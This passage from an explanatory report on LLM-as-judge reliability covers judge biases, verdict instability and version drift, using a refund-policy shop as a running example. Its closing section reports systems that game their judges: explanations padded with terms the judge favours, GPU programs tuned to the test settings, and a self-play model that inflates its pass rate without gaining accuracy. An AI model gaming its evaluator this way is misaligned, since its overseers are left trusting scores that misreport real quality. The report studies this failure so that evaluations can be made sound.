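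The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was the best at judging relevance, with a kappa of 0.64. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa for factual support, 0.70, but the differences between judges on that question were within the margin of error. Both models were among the six that drafted the labels before a person reviewed them, which may have raised their scores. All the pairs came from one long report.

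Part of the disagreement about relevance arose because the prompt combined whether a page was on the same topic with whether it provided supporting information, which was meant to be a separate question. Judges therefore often disagreed about pages like the calculus textbook, which was on topic but contradicted the claim.

### Is the document still in force?

A reply can match a genuine document and still be wrong because a newer version has replaced that document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice this, using internet technical standards. In 48 cases, an answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other.

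In some runs, the judge also received a line from a record of replaced standards. When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A program that looked up each standard in the record would have caught all 48.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, as might happen if nobody kept it up to date. This table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

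| Judge | No record | Record line reads "in force" | Record line reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. The judges usually passed the outdated citation without comment, so their explanations gave a reader no reason to suspect a problem. When Shah and colleagues added a way to report that the record conflicted with the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 citations, but no other judge used it more than three times.

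Warning the judges that the record was incomplete led three of them to catch most of the errors they had begun to miss, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers citing standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of these standards outdated with no record, none with the record alone, and eight again with the record and the warning. The warning seems to have made it disregard the record rather than weigh it against the texts. Every standard the judges wrongly called outdated had nearly the same title as the newer document, so without a record, they may have treated similar titles as a sign of replacement.

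The shop could run into this problem whenever it changes its policy. Suppose it shortened its refund deadline from 60 days to 30, but the old policy is still among the documents the assistant searches. The assistant finds the old version and promises a customer 60 days. If the judge receives only the passages the assistant retrieved, it passes the reply because the reply matches the old policy.

The judge therefore needs the policy in force for that customer's order, and the shop has to supply it separately from the assistant's search. A program can choose the right version from the order date, so the judge doesn't have to work out which one applies. The passages the assistant retrieved still help find the cause of a failure. If the reply matches them but contradicts the policy in force, the shop needs to fix its document store. If it matches neither, the assistant probably misread the text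 or made up the deadline.

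## Which irrelevant features sway a judge?

A judge that has the right policy may still respond to irrelevant features of a reply. Suppose the shop adds a line to its assistant's prompt asking for fuller explanations with headings and bullet points. The new replies are longer and tidier, but they give the wrong refund deadline as often as before. If the judge favours long or well-formatted text, the new version will score higher anyway.

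Researchers call a judge *biased* when a feature systematically changes its verdicts even though the quality of the output stays the same. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes bias from ordinary error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it cannot calculate the root has made an error, but a judge that accepts 7 only when the wrong answer is longer or worded more confidently is biased.

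### Changing one feature at a time

To measure bias separately from error, Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench. It starts with pairs of responses for which people have already chosen the better one. To test a feature such as length or tone, they have a language model rewrite both responses, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening it in the better one, while keeping the content as similar as possible. They discard the rewritten pair if a stronger model doesn't pick the better response. To test position, they only swap the order of the responses.

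The benchmark's error rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and gets 12 of those 80 wrong after the change, its error rate is 15%. The table shows the rates for five of the 18 judges tested.

| Advantage given to the worse response | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
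| Greater length | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 13.0% | 41.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 12.2% | 22.4% |
| Confident tone | 5.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| Citations | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Specific details | 1.7% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| First position | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 25.4% | 45.8% |
| Average of all 12 biases | 10.2% | 11.8% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 22.2% |

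Four of these five judges, all from 2025, have similar averages but different weaknesses. Length misled o4-mini most often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more easily misled by formatting and Kimi K2 by position. Small models trained specifically as judges did worse; Prometheus-7B averaged 42.4%.

Some verdicts would have changed even without bias, because rewriting a response can make a close comparison easier or harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to about 81.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 correct verdicts to wrong ones and only 118 wrong verdicts to correct ones. But the fall in accuracy probably understates the bias, since the benchmark kept only rewritten pairs that a strong model still judged correctly.

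A test also needs changes that *should* affect the verdict, because a judge that gives every reply 8 out of 10 would pass a test made up only of irrelevant changes. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) includes both kinds in a test of judges that grade answers about images. GPT-5.1's and Gemini 3 Pro's scores were about equally steady when an image was altered without changing its meaning. But when a black rectangle replaced the image, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 91% of the possible amount on average, and GPT-5.1's by 19%. The shop could run a similar check by turning a correct reply into bullet points, which shouldn't affect the verdict, and then making the reply wrong by changing "30 days" to "60 days", which should lead to a different verdict.

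### Position and the order-swap test

A pairwise judge has position bias if it tends to choose the first answer, or the second, because of its position. Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals how often the winner changes. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the winner changed in 12.6% of 500 pairs for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.3% for Gemma 4 26B and 20.0% for gpt-oss-120b.

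Older open models can be far worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four judges from 2024 chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs overall when the answers were swapped, and Gemma 2 did so in 78.8%. Random variation between runs, which the next section covers, cannot explain rates this high. If a judge chooses one answer with probability $p$ regardless of order, it contradicts itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. A rate below 50% doesn't rule out position bias, so a team should also count how often the judge chooses the first answer.

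In a hypothetical test, the shop compares its old and new assistants on 100 questions. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and must pick a winner each time.

| What the judge chose | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The new version both times | 36 |
| The old version both times | 24 |
| Whichever answer came first | 34 |
| Whichever answer came second | 6 |

The winner flips in 40 pairs. The judge favours the first answer in 34 of them, compared with about 20 if the flips were random. The new version's win rate depends on how the shop handles these 40 pairs.

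| Method | New version's win rate |
|---|---|
| Always show the new version first | 70% |
| Always show the new version second | 42% |
| Average both orders | 56% |
| Treat flips as ties, each worth half a win | 56% |
| Leave flips out | 60% |

If the gate requires a 60% win rate, the new version passes when the judge always sees it first, but fails when the shop averages the verdicts from both orders. Here, the shop would get the same win rate by calling it a tie, worth half a win, whenever the verdict flips with the order, because a flipped pair has one win in two verdicts. The two methods can differ if the judge can declare ties. A win in one order and a tie in the other averages to three-quarters of a win, but counts as only half a win if every disagreement is treated as a tie.

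Leaving out the flips also lets the new version pass, but it discards the pairs that were hardest for the judge to separate. Even the 36 to 24 lead on the remaining pairs is weak evidence, because a lead at least that large for either version would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the two were equally good.

The scoring rule may also explain why one method of reducing bias helped on MT-Bench but hurt on LLMBar in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which compared several methods on five judges. The method shows a judge each pair of responses in both orders and records a tie if its verdicts disagree. This raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. It lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other has appealing, distracting features. LLMBar has no ties among its labels, so a pair with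 conflicting verdicts counts as completely wrong even though the judge was right in one order, whereas averaging the two orders would have given half credit.

Soumik also tested for position bias with pairs of identical responses and found almost none. This test is easy because a judge can detect that the texts match and declare a tie. On real MT-Bench pairs, the order-swap rule produced ties in 32.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4. A more detailed prompt reduced this to 12.5%, mainly because the judge gave contradictory verdicts less often.

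### Length and formatting

To isolate the effect of length, Soumik used 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. The formatting pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. An unbiased judge should call both kinds of pair a tie.

Each published bias score is the share of verdicts favouring the longer or formatted answer minus the share against it. Counting ties as half a win converts the scores to win rates, which show what a gate would record if a new version added only padding or only markdown.

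| Judge | Win rate for the markdown version | Win rate for the padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 48% |

Three of the five judges favoured padding. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise answer, but by a net of only six pairs, which could be chance unless it called most pairs ties. Every judge except GPT-4o strongly favoured markdown. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the shop's request for bullet points could therefore produce a large apparent improvement by itself.

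People may like some formatting too, so a judge that prefers it isn't always wrong. Two people who compared 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, but the four judges with a strong preference chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Longer answers can also be better. When Soumik compared complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. An instruction to prefer short replies could make a judge worse at spotting missing steps.

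Newer judges resist these features fairly well when one answer is objectively wrong. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer to a math problem 94.0% of the time when the wrong answer was longer, and 97.6% of the time when the wrong answer was better formatted. For Gemma 4, the figures were 76.4% and 91.2%. Bias probably matters more when two answers are nearly equal in quality, as they often are at a release gate.

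In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), ratings of wordiness by three newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people. Most of this gap may come from having too few human ratings, because the human averages were noisy and correcting for their measured reliability would raise 0.44 to about 0.79.

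Soumik recommends putting responses into the same format before judging them. The shop could use a program to remove the markdown from both versions' replies and rerun the comparison. If the new version's lead disappears, it came from the formatting, and people can decide whether that formatting benefits customers. Length is harder to equalise without changing the content, so the shop could check whether the new version wins only when its reply is much longer, and have someone read those pairs.

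### Confident tone and invented sources

Suppose the shop asks its assistant to cite the returns policy, and the assistant starts writing "Under section 4.2 of our policy, you have 60 days" when there is no section 4.2. The invented citation makes the reply look better researched.

Yin and colleagues had judges choose between correct answers without citations and wrong answers with fabricated ones, using questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. They also tried two remedies. One added a warning about this specific bias to the judge's prompt. The other was self-critique, in which the judge looked for signs of bias in its first verdict and then decided again. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

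| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemma did no better than guessing. Confident tone had much less effect. When the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hedged, the three judges still chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Those questions came from the same dataset, so the judges' trouble with fabricated citations is probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

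Self-critique corrected only 28 of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had judged wrongly, while the warning corrected 62. In typical failures, the critique correctly identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still described the original verdict as unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

Across all seven biases in the study, self-critique improved 20 of 21 results, while the warning sometimes made results slightly worse. But the test could not show whether either remedy made the judge overcorrect. The answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored 100%. The shop should also include correct replies that cite the real policy, and check that the judge still accepts them after a warning. Giving the judge the policy would let it check the citations.

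### Labels that name the author

Information about who wrote an answer can change its score even when the text stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 as ingredients for a story, and the judges rated the selections. The models wrote no text themselves, so a judge could not recognise its own writing style.

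The researchers then labelled the same selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". On a seven-point scale, the judges rated selections an average of 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own than to unlabelled work, while GPT-5.5 mainly gave lower scores to work labelled as another model's.

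In a second test, which used research proposals, the effect on overall ratings was smaller, at 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and the "own" label raised ratings for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. Model names can also affect scores. Chae and colleagues cite 2025 work by Saraf and others in which the name Claude raised scores from three commercial judges and the name Gemini lowered them.

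Claims about popularity have a similar effect. When JudgeBiasBench added a statement that most people preferred the worse response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 19.5% of its correct verdicts. A team can avoid most of these effects by removing model names, version names and earlier verdicts from the judge's prompt. Otherwise, a log entry such as "improved version" might raise a release's score by a few points, although none of these studies tested that wording.

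### Why self-preference is hard to measure

Judges may also favour text that they or related models wrote, even when they aren't told who wrote it. A judge that rates its own output highly does not prove this bias, because that output may be better.

In the story test by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 rated its own unlabelled selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjustment for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, self-preference averaged 0.003 points among the eight judges that distinguished clearly between selections. Individual judges still varied considerably, so a particular judge may still favour its own selections even though the average is near zero.

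Awuni and colleagues used a *crossed design*, in which every judge compares outputs from every model family, to separate quality from preference. Their judges came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and none graded its own outputs. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available wins, 7.6 percentage points more than the 54.4% they received from the other three judges. The Qwen judge gave other families' responses an average of 46.0%, but that 16-point gap overstates its bias because the other judges also favored Qwen's responses.

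The same comparison showed that the Yi judge favored Yi responses, which was hard to see because those responses were weak. It gave them 49.7% of the wins, which looks neutral, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%. Across the four families, judges gave their own family's responses 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more of the wins than the other judges did. Taking human verdicts into account did not shrink this gap, although the two people who gave those verdicts agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

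Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. On average, each word or word fragment in that text was about twice as predictable to them as in other text. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity caused the preference, because the same features could make text both predictable and appealing.

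*Verifiable tasks*, such as mathematics problems with known answers, offer another way to separate quality from bias. A judge is right to choose its own solution when that solution is correct and the other is wrong, but the same preference is harmful when its own solution is the wrong one. Wei-Lin Chen and others used this approach in 2025 and, according to Chae and colleagues, found that stronger models favoured their own outputs more, but largely because those outputs were better. The method cannot determine whether a judge unfairly favours its own tone.

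For open-ended answers, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses that two other models had scored as nearly equal. It measured how much more often each of 20 judges chose its own response, in both orders of presentation, than it chose a randomly designated response from two other models. The difference ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually chose the other model's response.

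These figures probably mix self-preference with style preferences that other judges share. Yang and colleagues' baseline designates one of two outside responses at random, so it cannot remove preferences for style as they intended. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges like, choosing its own responses will look like self-preference. A crossed design, in which other judges compare the same responses, would show whether they liked LongCat's just as much.

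A team that switches its assistant to a model from the same family as its judge could mistake the judge's bias toward that family for an improvement. To check, it can repeat the comparison with a judge from a different family than either version's model. Awuni and colleagues found that when one member of a judge panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. If only the assistant's prompt changes, both versions use the same model, so family bias should largely cancel out, though length and formatting biases will not.

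### Do general remedies reduce bias?

Some remedies make a judge agree more often with people without making it less biased. Soumik's most successful method on MT-Bench combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and an order swap. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But Claude's bias towards markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the formatted answer.

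Reasoning alone reduced formatting bias more, to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. A rubric alone helped little and lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by eight points. None of the methods consistently reduced length bias.

Yang and colleagues had the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria and then took the majority, which reduced their measure of self-preference by an average of 31.5%. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead corrects the judge's confidence after its verdicts. If a judge is 80% confident when it chooses answers from its own family, but people agree with only 65% of those choices, the correction lowers its confidence in them. The method reduced such mismatches and improved predictions of human preferences, but a team needs representative human verdicts to learn the correction,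 and if those people also favour long answers, the corrected judge will too.

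## How stable is a verdict across runs, prompts and model versions?

A judge's verdict can change even when the reply stays the same. Suppose the shop has its judge grade 200 saved replies on Monday, and 80% pass. On Tuesday it grades the same replies, and 78% pass. A week later somebody rewords the judge's prompt, and 83% of the same replies pass. The next month the shop moves to a newer version of the judge model, and 71% pass. Repeating the runs helps with the difference between Monday and Tuesday, but not with the effects of a new prompt or model.

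### Running the same judge again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can give different verdicts on the same input. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. Verdicts on most questions were fairly stable, with median rates of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge had eight questions with rates above 20%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, which made the choice harder. Their order varied randomly between trials, so position bias may account for some of the changes.

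Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found the same problem in newer judges, using a fixed model version, a temperature of zero and ten runs per comparison. On Arena-Hard, two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates count disagreements between pairs of runs, so a nine-to-one split counts as 20%, whereas Yagubyan would count it as 10%. One possible cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is that servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences that depend on the other requests can change a close decision.

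Across ten runs, Gemini changed its verdict on only about one comparison in eight, and the overall results hardly moved. The same models were in the top three and the top five every time. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less steady, and their top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

The choice of test questions often affects the pass rate more than the judge's noise between runs does. If 80% of replies to 200 questions pass, the pass rate has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 2.8 percentage points. If two runs of the judge disagree on 5% of replies, averaging more runs would lower this to about 2.6 points at best, while doubling the number of questions would lower it to 2.0. Judge noise matters more when the shop compares two versions on the same questions, because some of the variation between questions then cancels out.

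### What majority voting can fix

Suppose a reply gives the wrong refund amount, and the judge correctly rejects it in 70% of runs. If the shop runs the judge five times and takes the majority verdict, the judge needs to be right at least three times. With independent runs, the probability is:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

Suppose the judge accepts another wrong reply in 70% of runs. A majority vote across several runs is then more likely to accept that reply than a single run is.

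| Number of runs | Majority is right if each run is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each run is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |

These figures apply to a single reply, not to a judge's average accuracy. A judge with 70% average accuracy might always be right on 70% of replies and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting would change nothing.

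Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that some judges make nearly the same errors every time they are run. Across repeated runs of Qwen3 models on LLMBar, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that all runs on an item are right or wrong together. Five votes raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. By the paper's formula, a judge with an average accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of 0.95 would still be right 70% of the time after five votes.

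Voting can help more when a judge's verdicts vary a lot between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on the same inputs. Even the most repeatable, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons. On a test of whether summaries were consistent with their articles, taking the majority of three runs raised the judges' balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling instead lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is within the usual variation between runs.

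In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority verdict of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took 11 trials on average. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 trials were not enough to reach 95%. Yagubyan recommends up to 50 trials for borderline questions in high-stakes evaluations such as release decisions. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

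Tiwari tested two small local judges and found that the more repeatable one, LLaMA-3-8B, was less accurate. Its scores were off by an average of 27.7 points out of 100, compared with 18.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. On mathematics questions, its scores barely correlated with human ratings (0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen). The judges were scoring answers from a tiny GPT-2 model, so they might be more or less accurate on a modern assistant's answers. Sunkavalli found something similar with larger judges. Their essay scores were highly repeatable after one or two runs but usually less accurate than a second trained person's.

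### Rewording the judge's prompt

To test the effect of wording, Yagubyan wrote a second prompt that asked for the same decision and tried both prompts on ten questions with each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs (25%). Each majority came from 20 trials, and a 20-trial majority matched the 50-trial verdict about 97% of the time, so chance would probably explain only about one of the five changes. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

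Wording can also affect how strict one judge is compared with another. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the essay-marking instructions, the order of 11 judges from most lenient to strictest stayed almost the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89, where 1 means an identical order) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

A change in average score does not show whether a new prompt is stricter or simply less able to tell good replies from bad ones. *Item response theory* can separate these effects. Exam designers use it to distinguish a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges by assuming that each item has one underlying quality, $\theta$, whichever prompt the judge receives. The probability that it scores at least $k$ with prompt $p$ is:

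$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an item has a 50% chance of scoring at least $k$, so a stricter prompt has a higher $\beta_{pk}$. The parameter $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. The table gives invented values for three wordings of the shop's prompt, with a good reply at $\theta = 1$ and a poor one at $\theta = -1$.

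| Wording | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ for a pass | Good reply passes | Poor reply passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Stricter | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Less discriminating | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 38% |

The shop could make up for the stricter wording by lowering its pass mark, but that would not help with the wording that makes good and poor replies harder to tell apart.

Choi and colleagues made small changes to judges' prompts, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and then applied two checks. The first measures how much the spread of quality among items with the same score varies between prompts, and should be below 0.1. The second measures the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and should be above 0.7. GPT-4o's ratings of summary coherence failed the first check (0.29) but easily passed the second (0.94), which suggests that the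 prompt was the problem. Gemini 2.5's ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their articles were steady across prompts (0.07), but its estimates were too uncertain (0.55).

A low score on the second check can result from items that hardly differ in quality or a scale that is too coarse, as well as from a weak judge. All seven judges scored only 0.34 to 0.53 when they rated on a two-point scale whether chatbot replies were understandable. The model also estimates quality from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing can pass both checks. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges with people as a separate step.

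### Replacing the judge model

Changing the judge model can change verdicts even after voting has removed most of the random noise. Yagubyan's two judges were both OpenAI models, but their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51).

When different models agree, it may be because they read an unclear rule the same way. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the Thai bar exam. The marking rules did not specify how to grade answers that reached the correct conclusion but left out a decisive legal provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Of 26 judge models, 22 scored close to the more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. A team that tried several of these models would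 probably not have noticed that the rule was unclear.

A new version of the same model can also shift scores considerably. Sunkavalli had older and newer models grade the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
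| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer versions of a judge were not always stricter or closer to the human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays about as well as Sonnet 4.5 (correlation with the human scores was 0.53, compared with 0.51), but it scored them much more harshly, and weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

This is why scores from the old and new judges are not directly comparable. Suppose the shop's old assistant averaged 80 with the old judge, and its new assistant averages 74 with the new judge. The lower score could mean a worse assistant or a stricter judge. To find out, the shop can have the new judge grade the old assistant's saved replies. If they average 70, the new assistant is four points better on the new judge's scale. The shop also needs to reset any fixed pass mark.

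Adding a constant to a new judge version's scores is often not enough to make them comparable with the old version's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 higher, so adding any constant would widen one of these gaps. Across the three pairs of models, replacing the judge changed 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, which was 12 to 35 percentage points more than changed between two runs of the same version.

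The largest change came from a minor update, Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific reasons for each one. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the problem did not appear when the model judged code reviews. A prompt that works well with one version may fail with the next, and a test on one kind of text may miss a failure that occurs on another.

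Zhang and Yang propose that a team make about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples before adopting a new judge version. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it. If it ranks the examples differently, the team should regrade the old outputs or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, adjusting them may be enough. Zhang and Yang chose the exact thresholds for these decisions after seeing most of their data, but then tested them on two more pairs of models. In one pair, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two models gave opposite accept-or-reject verdicts on 33% of proposals. Adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%.

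A judge can also change without the team knowing, for example when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects such changes with *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. The current judge regrades some anchors at regular intervals. Changes to the assistant cannot affect these saved answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. The method correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs where Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li made the judge's prompt stricter.

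Li accumulates evidence from anchor scores over time, with a threshold that limits the total risk of a false alarm however often the team checks. Running an ordinary significance test on recent scores each time a new one arrives is simpler, but in Li's experiments it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of one.

The number of anchors depends on how small a change the team needs to detect. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change would have taken about 100 essays. The shop should save its assistant's replies as well as their scores, so that a new judge can grade them if the old one becomes unavailable. Claude Sonnet 4's provider cut off access to it partway through Sunkavalli's study.

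## What happens when a system is optimised against its judge?

A judge can become less reliable without changing if a team keeps adjusting its product to raise the judge's scores. Say 80 of the shop's 100 test replies are right, and the judge accepts 95% of right replies and 30% of wrong ones, for a pass rate of 82%. The shop tries two new prompts. The first corrects four wrong replies and raises the pass rate to about 85%. The second leaves all 20 wrong replies wrong but makes them sound more authoritative. The judge now accepts 60% of them, which raises the pass rate to 88%, so the shop will keep the second prompt if it goes by the pass rate.

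A team that keeps whichever version scores best will keep real improvements, but also any errors that the judge can't detect. This effect is called *selection pressure*. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because the choice depends only on the score.

### Improvements that exist only in the score

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a system that reviews contracts. A program repeatedly rewrote the system's prompt, and a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. After one rewrite, the system filled every explanation with terms the judge favoured. Their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding faulty clauses. The test sets for this kind of review had fewer than 20 cases each, so the percentages are rough.

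Selection often produces real gains too. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models write faster programs for graphics chips, and kept each new program that beat the previous one on a few test settings. Of the 53 improvements, 37 carried over to a setting outside those tests and 16 did not. Two of those 16 had reached the limits of the hardware, but in most of the others the model had tuned the program to the test settings without being asked to.

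Selection can exploit a judge's errors only if they also differ between outputs. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same number of points to every output still ranks them correctly. The risk for the shop is a judge that overrates some wrong replies more than others.

### A higher pass rate without higher accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's pass rate can drift from true accuracy. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote several answers to each of a set of grade-school maths questions and judged them without a reference answer. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those it had accepted. This is a form of *self-play*, because one model both writes and judges the answers. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key that the model never saw. The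 model had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers it could accept.

On 1,319 test questions, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy barely changed (20.9% before training and 20.2% after). Zhou also had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers from a smaller set of questions. It accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after, so the judge becoming more lenient with training does not fully explain the rise. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average after training, so a preference for longer answers does not explain it either. In a control experiment that rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's overestimate hardly changed.

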